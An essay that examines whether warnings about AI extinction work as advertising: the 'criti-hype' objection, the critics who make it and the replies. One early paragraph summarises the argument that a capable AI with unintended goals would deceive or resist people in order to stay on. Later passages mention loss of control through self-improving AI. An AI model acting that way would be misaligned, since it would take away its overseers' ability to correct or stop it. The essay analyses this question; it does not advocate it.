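# Are warnings about superhuman AI a form of advertising? The "criti-hype" objection and the officials who repeat the warnings

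## What "criti-hype" means and how the word came to be used about AI

Criti-hype is criticism of a technology that accepts its promoters' inflated claims and turns them into warnings. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in a February 2021 essay. Since 2023, critics of the AI industry have applied the word, or the idea behind it, to extinction warnings, which are public statements that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Some of the best-known warnings come from people who build the technology. Critics say these warnings exaggerate what AI can do, and that the exaggeration helps AI companies raise money.

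Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary, and some commercial contracts have their own. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual field. Writers don't always distinguish the two. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour describes AGI as exceeding human capacities in virtually any intellectual domain, which others would call superintelligence.

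Many warnings connect the two through recursive self-improvement. An AI good enough at AI research would build a better successor, which would build a better one again, until people could no longer follow the process. Seymour attributes the further argument, that such an AI could cause human extinction, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A system can become very capable without acquiring good goals, and training might leave it with a goal that nobody intended. Whatever the goal, the system will pursue it more successfully if it stays switched on and gathers resources, so it has a reason to deceive or resist anyone who might interfere. Seymour rejects the argument because he thinks a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does.

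Hype here means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence and attract money, attention or support. People can sincerely believe such claims, and some may later come true, but they can still do harm in the meantime. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, argues that overestimating a technology's abilities may expose the public to dangerous products and lead governments to adopt misguided policies.

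An AI bubble exists when prices and spending on AI exceed what its future earnings can support. Nobody can observe future earnings, so people can only suspect a bubble while it lasts. A bubble can also form around a technology that works. In August 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described bubbles as times when "smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Computer Weekly's *Why we should all be worried about the AI bubble* gives an example of a deal that arouses suspicion: Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, raised $2 billion at a $10 billion valuation when it had no products, customers or revenue.

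Vinsel himself connected hype and bubbles in a 2023 article for MIT Sloan Management Review, *Don’t Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*. Drawing on the business scholars Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, he wrote that bubbles depend on stories about how a new technology will develop, and that the early stories are almost always wrong. Some people fear both a bubble and AI itself. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned that people could lose control of advanced AI, also thinks investors may "run for the exits" if progress slows, according to The Decoder's *Warnings about runaway expectations are growing louder throughout the AI industry*.

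### Vinsel's essay

Vinsel begins his 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*, with a pattern in writing about new technology. Entrepreneurs and their publicists promise that self-driving cars, genetic engineering or cryptocurrencies will soon transform society. Some critics accept that the change will be extraordinary but predict dangers instead of benefits. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes the passage in which Vinsel compares these critics to people who take start-ups' press releases and "cover them with hellscapes". Vinsel then defines criti-hype as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype".

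Criti-hype is criticism that both feeds on hype and feeds it. It starts from the promoters' account of the technology and carries that account to new audiences, including people who would have ignored an advertisement. Vinsel thought critics could profit from the hype too, and he had academics in mind as well as journalists. Since at least the 1990s, he wrote, university researchers have won large grants to study the social and moral side of one "emerging" technology after another, and many of them repeated the industry's claims or made bigger ones.

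Vinsel's main examples came from social media. Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and the documentary *The Social Dilemma* both warned that technology companies had learned to steer people's minds. Vinsel objected that they took the companies' own boasts at face value. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow had been making a similar argument. Advertisers pay for the power to persuade, so a company that sells advertising has good reason to exaggerate that power. On the podcast Machines Like Us, Doctorow pointed out that showing advertisements for cheerleading uniforms to cheerleaders doesn't require mind control. The seller has found the right audience, and the advertisement itself may persuade hardly anyone. In an interview quoted by Curmudgucation (2022), he similarly said that *The Social Dilemma* assumes the companies really did what they claim to have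 done.

Vinsel took part of his idea from David C. Brock, a historian of technology. In a 2019 essay on content moderation for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Brock contrasted "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have, with the "actual agonies" of the present. Doctorow gave an example on his blog, Pluralistic (2021), in the week Vinsel's essay came out. People agonised over how a self-driving car should choose between two victims in an unavoidable crash, as if such fine judgements would be the main difficulty. Manufacturers would love to have that problem, but their cars didn't drive reliably.

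Vinsel thought this kind of criticism mainly takes attention away from more serious problems. He returned to this point in an April 2024 essay on how scholars choose their topics, which the education researcher Neil Selwyn discusses in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*. Vinsel complained that academics who speak up for the poor and marginalised go on to study "barely existing" technologies, while ordinary people suffer from bad housing, dirty water and a lack of medicine. He wanted researchers to start with the suffering and then ask which technologies play a part in it. Selwyn adds an example from education, where software for monitoring students' exams at home provoked many critical articles during the pandemic, although most universities never adopted it. He grants that anticipating harms has some value, but doubts that criticism kept such products out of classrooms.

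Criti-hype may also lead to misdirected laws. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma 2024) discusses software marketed as able to read people's emotions from their faces, which Sharma regards as impossible. Jeff Merkley, a US senator, worried that governments could use it to identify dissidents with great accuracy. If Congress responded by banning the software at protests, employers could still use it to judge job applicants, and the ban would support the manufacturers' claim that it works. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act similarly emphasized mass emotional manipulation, until campaigners pressed the point that the science was unsound. The final Act bans emotion detection at work and in education, with exemptions for criminal investigations. The example is persuasive because emotion-reading software doesn't do what its makers say. Whether the lesson applies to extinction warnings depends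 on whether the abilities they describe are equally imaginary, which the two sides dispute.

### From social media to extinction

Doctorow's 2021 post already applied the word to AI scientists who predict mass unemployment from their own inventions, "seeming to confess to a sin while actually overpromising on their AI". He wrote that the point of admitting to being an evil genius is to claim to be a genius. In April 2022, he used the word in Pluralistic about a speech Barack Obama had given at Stanford, which blamed "the algorithm" for the spread of conspiracy theories. Doctorow accused Obama of repeating a myth that flatters the technology companies. He agreed with Obama about the conspiracy theories and agreed that large technology companies were at the centre of the problem, but thought he was wrong to credit them with the power to brainwash.

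People had also questioned the motives behind AI warnings before the subject became front-page news. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records the accusation that Elon Musk raised the alarm to increase sales or get ahead in a technical race, since he kept developing AI himself. The survey responds that commercial competition makes the race hard for anyone to stop, and that voicing concern still matters.

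Two open letters then brought the argument to a much larger public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,000 people signed within days. Alongside more familiar questions about propaganda and jobs, the letter asked whether society should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, agreed that misinformation, lost work and safety were real risks, but not in the way the letter implied. The "Stochastic Parrots" researchers, whose 2021 paper of that name covered the dangers of large language models, replied more sharply. They supported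 some of the letter's proposals, such as labelling synthetic media, but complained in a response quoted by Techdirt that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said that companies were overhyping their products and that talk of long-term risks was distracting from enforcing existing rules.

The May letter, a single sentence, said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Gizmodo counted over 350 executives, researchers and industry leaders among its signatories. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Popular Science for *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Most of these critics wrote of hype and distraction without using Vinsel's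 word "criti-hype". The technology site Motherboard made the connection explicit in a podcast episode that introduced Vinsel and his essay to listeners worried about AI doom.

Scholars also took up Brock's phrase. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) classes extinction risk among the wishful worries, meaning imagined threats that crowd out urgent ones. Nobody would find extinction a nice problem to have, so the wishful part has to be the assumption that AI will be powerful enough to cause it. A company that sells office software might be very glad if people thought its product could become that powerful.

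The word came back into use in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that AI could wipe out humanity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning had spread so widely when so many earlier ones had not. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that Coxon hadn't told anyone what to do about it. The earlier critics replied within a fortnight. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, called doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin", because both believe that AI will inevitably become autonomous and powerful. This is close to Vinsel's point about turning the press release upside down.

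By then, however, the word's meaning had begun to change. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) defines criti-hype as "hyperbolic self-criticism" that insiders use to promote the power of their technology. Vinsel's original targets included academics and journalists who were not selling the technology, and his definition did not require an intent to promote it.

### Motive, effect and capability

The accusation that extinction warnings are advertising therefore contains at least three claims, which opinion writers tend not to separate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that arguments against worrying about extinction have appeared far more often in the media than in academic work, and tries to restate the popular ones with explicit premises. Making the premises explicit helps with the advertising accusation too.

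The motive claim is that people issue extinction warnings for commercial gain. Marx (2026) makes this claim in the title *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, which continues "So It Can Fill Its Pockets". The effect claim is that the warnings benefit AI companies, whatever the speaker intends. Serazio (2026) needs only this claim to argue, in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, that a warning can double as a pitch for the technology's extraordinary power. The capability claim is that the warnings rest on an exaggerated account of what AI can do or soon will do. The computer scientist and author Cal Newport gives a plain version of this claim when he writes of superintelligent machines, "We have no idea how to create such machines."

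Any of these claims can be true while the other two are false. Only the claim about motive is true if a chief executive warns of extinction purely to impress investors, but they get scared and sell, and the danger turns out to be just as described. Only the claim about benefit to the company is true if a researcher resigns out of sincere concern and describes her employer's systems accurately, but investors read her letter as proof of a powerful product and buy shares. Only the claim about capability is true if someone sincerely overestimates what next year's models will do, and the resulting alarm leads a legislature to impose expensive rules on the industry.

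Critics combine the claims in different ways. Seymour says he doesn't doubt that Coxon and others speak in good faith, so he drops the motive claim and keeps the other two. Jones makes all three. Vinsel's definition requires the capability and effect claims, since criticism can't feed on hype unless the claims it repeats are inflated, but it doesn't cover the critic's motive. Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, relies on the effect claim, so on this view even an accurate warning could be objectionable. Green argues that hype is a problem because it concentrates power and resources in the AI industry and weakens democratic control, and that correcting its inaccuracies would miss the point.

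Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Evidence about motive includes what the speaker stood to gain or lose, and what they said in private or before they had anything to sell. The claim about effect concerns investors, customers and governments, and it is hard to test because AI companies might have raised the same money without mentioning extinction. The claim about capability depends on what AI can do at a given date, so a description that was hype when Vinsel wrote in 2021 may have become accurate since. Proof that Coxon was sincere would refute Marx's accusation as it applies to Coxon, but would not affect Serazio's or Newport's.

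## The case that extinction warnings work as advertising

The hype critics, meaning the scholars and writers who make the criti-hype objection to extinction warnings, argue mainly about the warnings' effects. They describe several ways a warning could help an AI company, most of which would work even if the speaker were sincere. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) tries to reconcile these critics with the people who fear extinction. According to the paper, talk of extinction makes a company's technology sound sophisticated, steers regulation in its favour, attracts recruits and encourages investment. Media companies also profit, because stories about doom attract readers.

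### Danger as proof of power

In the simplest version of the argument, a machine that could kill everyone would have to outwit scientists, armies and governments. Someone who believes such a machine is coming will probably believe that a tamer version could do most kinds of work. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, jokes that an AI that can wipe out civilization "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". A business that believes AI will be this capable will buy it early, for fear that its rivals will get there first, and an investor will pay for a share of future profits.

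Serazio thinks the companies need a story this large because AI costs so much. The business model is still speculative, and the investment pays off only if people bring AI into most of their working and private lives. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope for trillion-dollar stock market flotations, and a merely useful product wouldn't justify that price. But in more than seventy recent commercials for AI, Serazio found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, and the ones he describes show AI organizing a book club or helping with a eulogy. If warnings of danger help sell AI, they probably work on investors, engineers and governments rather than television viewers.

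Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, explained the appeal to those audiences in a 2023 essay for Undark. "Doomsaying is great marketing," he wrote, because the fear that AI will one day destroy humanity brings a more immediate fear of being left behind. Firms worry about competitors that have already adopted AI, while governments worry about China and may decide to spend more on AI and regulate it less. In an interview for Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026), Newport said that such talk may also help a company hire top engineers in San Francisco, many of whom already expect AI to bring on a new kind of end times.

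Grand descriptions have helped to fund AI from the start. Merchant (2026), a technology journalist, recalls in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* that John McCarthy said he invented the term "artificial intelligence" because he needed money for a summer study in 1956, after a duller proposal had failed. *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, a Literary Hub extract from a 2025 book by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, describes how AI researchers then won Cold War funding with huge claims, little evidence and talk of beating the Soviet Union. Bender and Hanna see the same habits in today's promoters, who mostly want higher valuations. Merchant thinks that by September 2026 the extinction story was displacing Donald Trump's story of AI as an instrument of American power, and that it left Anthropic and OpenAI in a position to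 make enormous profits.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the word "superhuman." In a 2024 essay for the magazine Noema, she argued that machines seem to surpass people only after their makers have reduced human intelligence to performing economically valuable tasks. On her account, calling AI superhuman is an exaggeration partly because it rests on a low estimate of people.

However, a warning about what AI may do in 2030 is little help to a law firm deciding whether this year's chatbot can check a contract. Investors are a likelier audience, since they pay for future profits, and the timing of some warnings has raised suspicion. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published a report on the dangers of self-improving AI just as it prepared to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion.

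But Newport describes a change of message that doesn't fit the theory well. AI executives had predicted for months that white-collar jobs would disappear. Newport told Amanpour and Company that, around the time Anthropic and OpenAI began talking to bankers about going public, Sam Altman said he was glad to have been wrong about jobs, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, softened his own forecast. Newport adds that the companies then emphasized superintelligence more. Still, if they thought fear alone impressed investors, this was an odd time to withdraw one of their most frightening predictions, especially since it implied large savings for employers.

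### The builders as guardians

A warning can also change who seems fit to control the technology. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, writes that AI's builders have cast themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians". If the danger is real and hard to understand, governments need experts, many of whom work for the companies. If the technology is also inevitable, letting the most responsible company build it first seems safest. That company would then need vast amounts of capital, few restrictions and the authority to make decisions, which O'Sullivan sarcastically calls a coincidence.

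In Jacobin, Seymour uses similar reasoning to explain why people go on building something they think has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction. "The risk is the justification," he writes. They reason that if conscientious people don't build it, worse people will. He traces the idea to 2015, when fear of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind, a laboratory Google had recently bought.

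The warnings can appeal to politicians too. Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* opens with a US Senate forum in late 2023, at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone present for their "p(doom)", or probability of doom. The answers reportedly ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna think the mathematical notation makes a guess look like a measurement, and that it appeals to powerful people because they can imagine themselves as heroes saving humanity. Such a wide range suggests that nobody was working from shared data, but it doesn't show that the low answers were right.

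Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied to the 2023 pause letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, objecting that talk of "powerful digital minds" credits software with intentions. A company whose model "decides" to do harm then looks like the keeper of a dangerous animal rather than the manufacturer of a faulty product. They wanted the law to hold builders accountable for what their systems produce. They agreed with the letter that unelected technology executives shouldn't make the big decisions about AI, but they didn't want academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money to make them either. They wanted a say for the people AI already affects, such as gig workers, artists and migrants at automated borders.

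Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote that statement, later worked with the philosopher Émile Torres to trace the builders' sense of mission to seven overlapping movements, which they grouped under the acronym TESCREAL. These include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in moral decisions now. Many people in these movements expect AGI to lead to either a near-perfect future or extinction, which would make building it properly the most important job in history. Bristow and colleagues report that the critics are unsure how many AI developers hold these beliefs, and some researchers complain that the acronym groups largely unrelated ideas. The account helps the hype critics explain how people could serve a company's interests without cynicism, since they might believe that humanity's survival depends on their employer staying ahead.

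However, a warning makes the builders look indispensable only if it comes with the claims that someone will build the technology anyway and that this company is more careful than the others. Without them, a listener might reasonably conclude that the government should take the technology away. *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, Newport's June 2026 essay for the New York Times, describes a case in which a government came close to doing that. In April, Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public because its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws could do severe damage. In June, the company released one version with safeguards for general use and another, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group. The Trump administration then put the models on an export-control list, citing national security, and Anthropic had to disable access for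 a time. Newport suspects that the earlier alarm was partly publicity, in which case the publicity got Anthropic's own product taken off the market.

### A distant danger and present harms

The critics' third argument is that extinction warnings draw attention away from the harms AI companies are causing now. Legislators, journalists and the public can attend to only so many problems at once, and extinction is more gripping than biased software. If it takes up hearings and front pages, the companies face less pressure over those harms. Calo points out that they also save money, because reducing bias, surveillance, job losses and energy use would cost them a great deal. He expected efforts to "mitigate the risk of extinction" to consist of vague papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories, which would cost very little.

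Bender and Hanna argue, mostly by example, that the doomsday scenario has already arrived for people harmed by existing AI. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters, after software searched 49 million photographs and wrongly matched his driving licence to a video frame of a thief. In February 2023 the same police force held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours after another false match. Both are Black, like most of the people whom facial recognition is known to have misidentified. Bender and Hanna also discuss "undressing" apps, which teenagers use to make fake pornography of their classmates.

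Margaret Mitchell, another of the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Marx considers the companies' effect on the environment a greater threat than rogue AI. In a passage quoted by Eye magazine, Bender and Hanna say they would expect people who worry about humanity's future to campaign for cutting carbon emissions, but instead see them racing to build models that use more and more energy.

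People often reply that society can worry about both kinds of harm. Calo agrees in theory, but says that in practice money and attention are finite. He adds that the signatories of the May 2023 statement seemed to accept this when they called reducing the risk of extinction a global "priority". He has a fair point about the word, but the full sentence places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war without ranking it above discrimination or fraud.

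Some evidence from lawmaking supports the critics. O'Sullivan cites President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned civil rights, labour and discrimination but put its firmest duties on the developers of very large models. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, observes that official lists of AI risks from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 didn't include the collapse of society. By September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was repeating the May statement, and a few months later, he writes, she pushed to water down much of the EU's AI Act. This order of events is suggestive, but many companies and governments had their own reasons to want a weaker law. The final Act's ban on emotion-reading software also shows that lawmakers still addressed some ordinary harms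 despite the alarm about extinction. The critics mostly assume that attention to one danger reduces attention to another, an assumption researchers have since tested in experiments.

### Two academic studies of AGI's promoters

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, the Catalan researcher Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves turned these complaints into a theory. He examined statements and documents from AGI's promoters, including Altman's blog posts, OpenAI's descriptions of its mission and interviews with Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He found nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern the technology: what AGI means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

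Belsunces Gonçalves argues that these uncertainties help the promoters. Ordinary hype is short-lived because a product eventually comes out and disappoints people. "Deep hype" is a promise to transform civilization at some indefinite time, so nobody can show that it has failed. The vagueness also attracts more investors, since each can imagine a different use for the technology. In his account, warnings and promises work together because both present AGI as momentous and on its way. The threat of extinction also lets technology leaders appear as what he calls "ethical guards" of the future. He gives the example of Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, which offers a way to prove one's identity in a world full of AI, and so a remedy for a problem that Altman's AI business helps create.

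The theory explains how excitement can outlast many disappointments, but the evidence for it is loose. Belsunces Gonçalves doesn't say how he chose his documents. In one passage he places the March 2023 pause letter six days after Altman's Senate testimony, which took place in May, so he has the order of the two publicity events reversed. Several of the forecasts he cites also have dates, so people will be able to check them. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that AGI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, and Hassabis has said it will begin to happen in 2030. Belsunces Gonçalves also assumes from the outset that AGI is technically infeasible. A reader who thinks it feasible could accept much of his description of the promoters' behaviour without calling it hype.

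Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, read far less material and explained the choice. He compared two essays from the autumn of 2024: Altman's roughly thousand-word *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is ten times as long. He used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text's wording and omissions support someone's authority.

Barkett found the same four moves in Amodei's and Altman's writing. First, each rejects the role of prophet but then makes prophecies. Amodei criticizes leaders who talk as if they were guiding their people to salvation, then forecasts that AI could double the human lifespan and cure most mental illness. Second, each presents AGI as the next stage of history. Altman puts an "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, as though nobody had chosen to build it. Third, each mentions risks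 but doesn't let them limit his forecast. Fourth, each describes a future that people could hardly reach without companies like his own, but leaves out investors, competitors and revenue.

Altman and Amodei compete with each other and have very different public images, so Barkett infers that the resemblance comes partly from their companies' position. He says Amodei's contradictions are "not evidence of bad faith". He acknowledges that he studied how the essays work, not whether anyone believed them, and that he had no comparable company to check his explanation against.

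The choice of essays matters more to the advertising objection than either limit. Both essays are optimistic, so they can show company leaders presenting themselves as guardians of the future, but not that frightening people makes a product look valuable. Amodei says he had previously said so little about AI's benefits partly because companies that dwell on them can come across as propagandists. He evidently expected readers to see the promises, rather than the warnings, as advertising.

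### Sincere belief and commercial use

Like Barkett, several other critics don't accuse the people issuing the warnings of bad faith. Calo, who counts some signatories of the May 2023 statement as mentors and friends, thinks most of them are genuinely worried. Seymour also treats Coxon and Evan Hubinger as sincere. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and put the chance of AI-driven extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, while Coxon said his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio argues that a statement can be both a warning and an advertisement, "intentional or not".

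Newport uses harsher language, but in his interview he also offered a fairly innocent explanation. He said companies might warn about AI to seem important, to recruit engineers or to obtain regulations that hold back competitors, but he thought the main reason was habit. People in Silicon Valley have discussed machines replacing humanity for so long that they no longer notice how strange it sounds elsewhere. He doubted that anyone had planned the warnings, because they had frightened the public and turned many people against AI.

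Sincere belief and commercial advantage can also reinforce each other. Engineers who believe AGI is near and dangerous would be more likely than those who think it a fantasy to join a company devoted to building it safely, and to accept low odds and long hours. Investors who share their expectations would offer the company more money than sceptics would. After some years the best-funded laboratories would employ many people who expect AGI, without anyone having lied. This would explain why the warnings come so often from the companies that have most to gain. The warnings could still be true, since people who understood a real danger early might join and fund the same companies.

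### Newport's dilemma

In the Times essay, Newport is much less forgiving of the companies. He calls their habit of describing terrible consequences while acting helpless to prevent them "doom trolling", and offers two possible explanations. They may really believe that their products have more than a trivial chance of wrecking the economy or killing everyone, in which case he says they must stop building at once and use all their resources to make other companies stop. Or they may not believe it, in which case they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He calls both possibilities monstrous. In *Dear AI Companies*, a post on his own site, Newport imagines Ford announcing that its F-150 trucks might burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist.

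The companies' usual answer is that someone less careful would build the technology if they didn't. Newport was responding to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 report that Fortune had connected with the company's flotation. In it, Anthropic wrote that AI that can build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. According to EM360Tech, the company also called for a verifiable way to slow or temporarily pause development. But it didn't offer to stop alone while the least cautious developers carried on.

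Newport's comparison with Ford omits a difference that makes this answer tempting. If Ford withdrew a dangerous truck, the people who would have driven it would be safe from it, whatever other carmakers did, but if Anthropic withdrew from AI, everyone, including its own staff, would still face the risk from a superintelligence that another company built. On the companies' reasoning, the choice therefore depends on how much one company's presence changes the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if a careful company stays and 12 per cent if it quits. Quitting then adds two percentage points of risk, and someone who sincerely fears AI could have good reason to stay. But suppose that the company's presence makes its competitors hurry, so that the chance is 10 per cent if it stays and only 8 per cent if it quits. In that case, staying adds two percentage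 points of risk.

History gives some support to the second possibility. OpenAI's founders thought the world needed a safer competitor to DeepMind. Amodei later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which has emphasized safety from the beginning. Each new company could present itself as the careful one, and as a result there are three leading laboratories where there was once one. Nobody knows how fast or how carefully DeepMind would have moved without competition. Still, an argument that every competitor can use to justify joining a race deserves suspicion, particularly when the person making it also stands to become rich.

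Newport replies that the possibility that someone else will do wrong doesn't entitle you to do it. He doesn't accept competition with China as an excuse, because managing relations between countries is a job for governments. He also writes that in the 1990s, American biotechnology companies that worried about genetic engineering lobbied Congress and international bodies for limits rather than rushing to clone humans before China could.

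The biotechnology example shows that an industry can ask for restraint without first building what it fears. It is less helpful for deciding what one company should do if its competitors have already started and no limits are in force. Newport also concedes that Amodei has called for regulation. Newport's dilemma leaves out the possibility that a company could believe its own warnings, keep building for now and work seriously for a rule that stopped everyone.

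A company that promises to slow down if others do can carry on as before until they do, though this doesn't settle whether Anthropic or anyone else is using warnings as advertising. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted by Tom's Hardware, doubted that Anthropic's report was a genuine call to slow down. Kayser-Bril also doubts the sincerity of the executives who signed the March 2023 letter, including Elon Musk, because none of them observed the pause they had asked for. The companies would be more believable if they said what would make them stop and which laws they would accept, and then spent money and influence on getting those laws passed.

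Newport wants AI companies to talk like ordinary manufacturers, explaining what their products are for and taking responsibility for any harm. That is good advice for a company that doesn't believe its own warnings, but one that believed them and kept building would do even more harm by keeping quiet. One reader made a similar objection under Newport's post, pointing out that fossil-fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their business carried grave risks and went to great lengths to hide them. Newport's dilemma doesn't apply to Coxon, who did what Newport says a believer should do and stopped building.

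### The nuclear comparison

Dangerous industries have usually played down their risks, as fossil-fuel companies did. Kayser-Bril, who heads the journalism team at AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, begins his essay with the tobacco industry. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence that smoking was harmful. They decided to call for more research, and other industries copied them. Even the nuclear power industry, Kayser-Bril writes, "always minimized the risk" of catastrophes at its reactors. He concludes that AI executives have found a radically new strategy of advertising future dangers to draw attention away from present ones.

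The comparison could equally count against him. If tobacco, oil and nuclear companies all played down their dangers, then executives have generally thought that danger is bad for business. So when an executive says his product might kill everyone, there is reason to suspect that he either believes it or has misjudged his audience. For the nuclear industry's silence to support the objection, critics need to explain why talk of danger would hurt a reactor company but help an AI company.

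Proponents of the advertising argument can explain why a warning might sell AI but not nuclear power, though Kayser-Bril doesn't spell this out. A meltdown suggests that the reactor is badly designed, and it doesn't make the electricity any more attractive to customers. In most extinction warnings, the machine is dangerous because it is so good at achieving its goals, which is also the ability customers want to buy. Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel than nuclear power, because buyers want a weapon to be dangerous. Barkett mentions Atoms for Peace, the US government's programme to promote nuclear energy. President Eisenhower launched it with a speech to the United Nations in the same month as the meeting at the Plaza Hotel, and he dwelt on the destructive power of atomic bombs before he promised cheap electricity from the same source. He did use fear of the atom to convey the promise of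 nuclear energy, but he was a head of state talking about weapons, not a company talking about reactors it hoped to sell.

The second difference is when a company can be held liable. People living near a reactor can sue after an accident, and regulators can shut the plant, but nobody can sue over an extinction that hasn't happened. If Kayser-Bril's theory is right, the same company should deny the harms that could cost it money today and speak freely about the ones that couldn't. Google's conduct is consistent with this. Kayser-Bril reports that in a recent lawsuit over addictive design, experts for Meta and Google's YouTube called the evidence of harm too weak, much as the tobacco companies would have done. Goudarzi (2023) lists Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, among the leading signatories of the May 2023 extinction statement.

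That is what the distraction argument predicts, but it is only one case, and different people spoke for the two parts of the company. Google's lawyers would have defended YouTube whatever Hassabis thought about extinction. The evidence would be stronger if companies that warn about extinction consistently fought claims about smaller harms, while companies silent about extinction did not. But Meta made the same defence in the same case without warning about extinction, so even this small comparison doesn't show that pattern.

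## The reply that the warnings are sincere and that motive does not settle truth

Even if everyone who has warned of extinction did so to raise money, AI might still be dangerous. People who sell smoke alarms profit from warning about house fires, but the danger is real. Rejecting a claim because the speaker stands to gain from it is a fallacy called the circumstantial ad hominem. The speaker's interest may explain why they gave a warning, but whether the warning is true depends on what AI systems can do and whether people can control them. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) applies this to the bosses of AI companies, and suggests that they may be trying to fool everyone about a technology that may also kill everyone.

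Few of the hype critics commit the fallacy outright. Seymour, for example, has a separate reason for doubting the danger, which is that he thinks language models have no goals of their own. But people often say "it's just marketing" as though that settled the matter.

### When a speaker's interest matters

A speaker's interest does matter when a listener has to take the speaker's word for something. The listener should ask how much likelier the speaker would be to give the warning if the danger were real than if it weren't. In an invented example, a listener starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will become extremely dangerous. An executive who profits from alarm would give a warning 90 per cent of the time whether or not the danger were real, so hearing it should leave the listener at 10 per cent. An outside researcher would give it 90 per cent of the time if the danger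 were real and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't, so her warning should move the listener to 50 per cent. Someone who would suffer badly for speaking out might give it 50 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 1 per cent of the time if it weren't, so that warning should move the listener to about 85 per cent.

The executive's warning is worthless as evidence in this example, so the listener's estimate of the risk should stay at 10 per cent, not fall. A critic who concludes that the warning is false because the executive has a motive to give it is treating a lack of evidence as evidence against the warning.

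The same arithmetic limits how much sincerity helps defenders of the warnings. A warning from an honest person who would have been just as frightened of a harmless system is no more informative than the executive's. Proof of sincerity rules out one explanation for a warning, but the listener still needs to know whether the speaker judges the danger well. Sincerity and judgment both matter less when the speaker offers evidence that other people can check.

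### Warnings from before the companies and outside them

The fear is older than the companies that critics accuse of exploiting it. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon surpass people, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, described an "intelligence explosion", now called recursive self-improvement. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

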